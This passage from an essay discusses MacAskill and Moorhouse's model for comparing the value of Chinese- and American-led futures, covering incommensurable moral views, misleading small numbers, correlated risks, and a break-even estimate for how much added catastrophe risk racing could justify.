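Someone unsure which view is right can't simply average the scores, because the views have no common unit. MacAskill and Moorhouse try several ways of converting between them and find that the method chosen changes which option ranks highest. They also acknowledge that some pairs of futures may not be comparable. For example, a future where people are free but poor might be neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as one where they are rich but unfree.

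Small numbers can also make a good future sound barren. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse says that a future worth one hundred-thousandth of the best could still be wonderful. Today's world without its pain and injustice might score no higher. A politician who heard that Chinese and American futures were worth 0.001 and 0.01 might conclude that neither mattered, although the difference between them could include the freedom of everyone alive.

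The model also treats its quantities as independent, but they are surely related. A frantic race could raise the risk of catastrophe, make a coup more likely and leave the survivors with worse values. MacAskill notes that a world that barely avoids extinction is likely to be poorly coordinated, so its future may be worth less than average.

The numbers are still useful for finding out where people disagree. Someone who says that losing to China would be a disaster may be assuming a high *cA*, a low *cD* or a very low *vC*, and each assumption needs different evidence. An argument about Xinjiang, for example, is relevant to *vC* but not to whether American courts could restrain a president with an automated army.

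The break-even is probably the most useful result, because it turns a claim about values into a question about risk. Someone who accepts the baseline and wants to race should be able to explain why racing would add less than 7 percentage points of catastrophe risk. If racing raised the democratic side's chance of winning only from 50 to 55 per cent, the limit would be about 2 points. Nobody can currently measure the added risk to within a few points, so a regime difference as small as the baseline's cannot settle whether to race.
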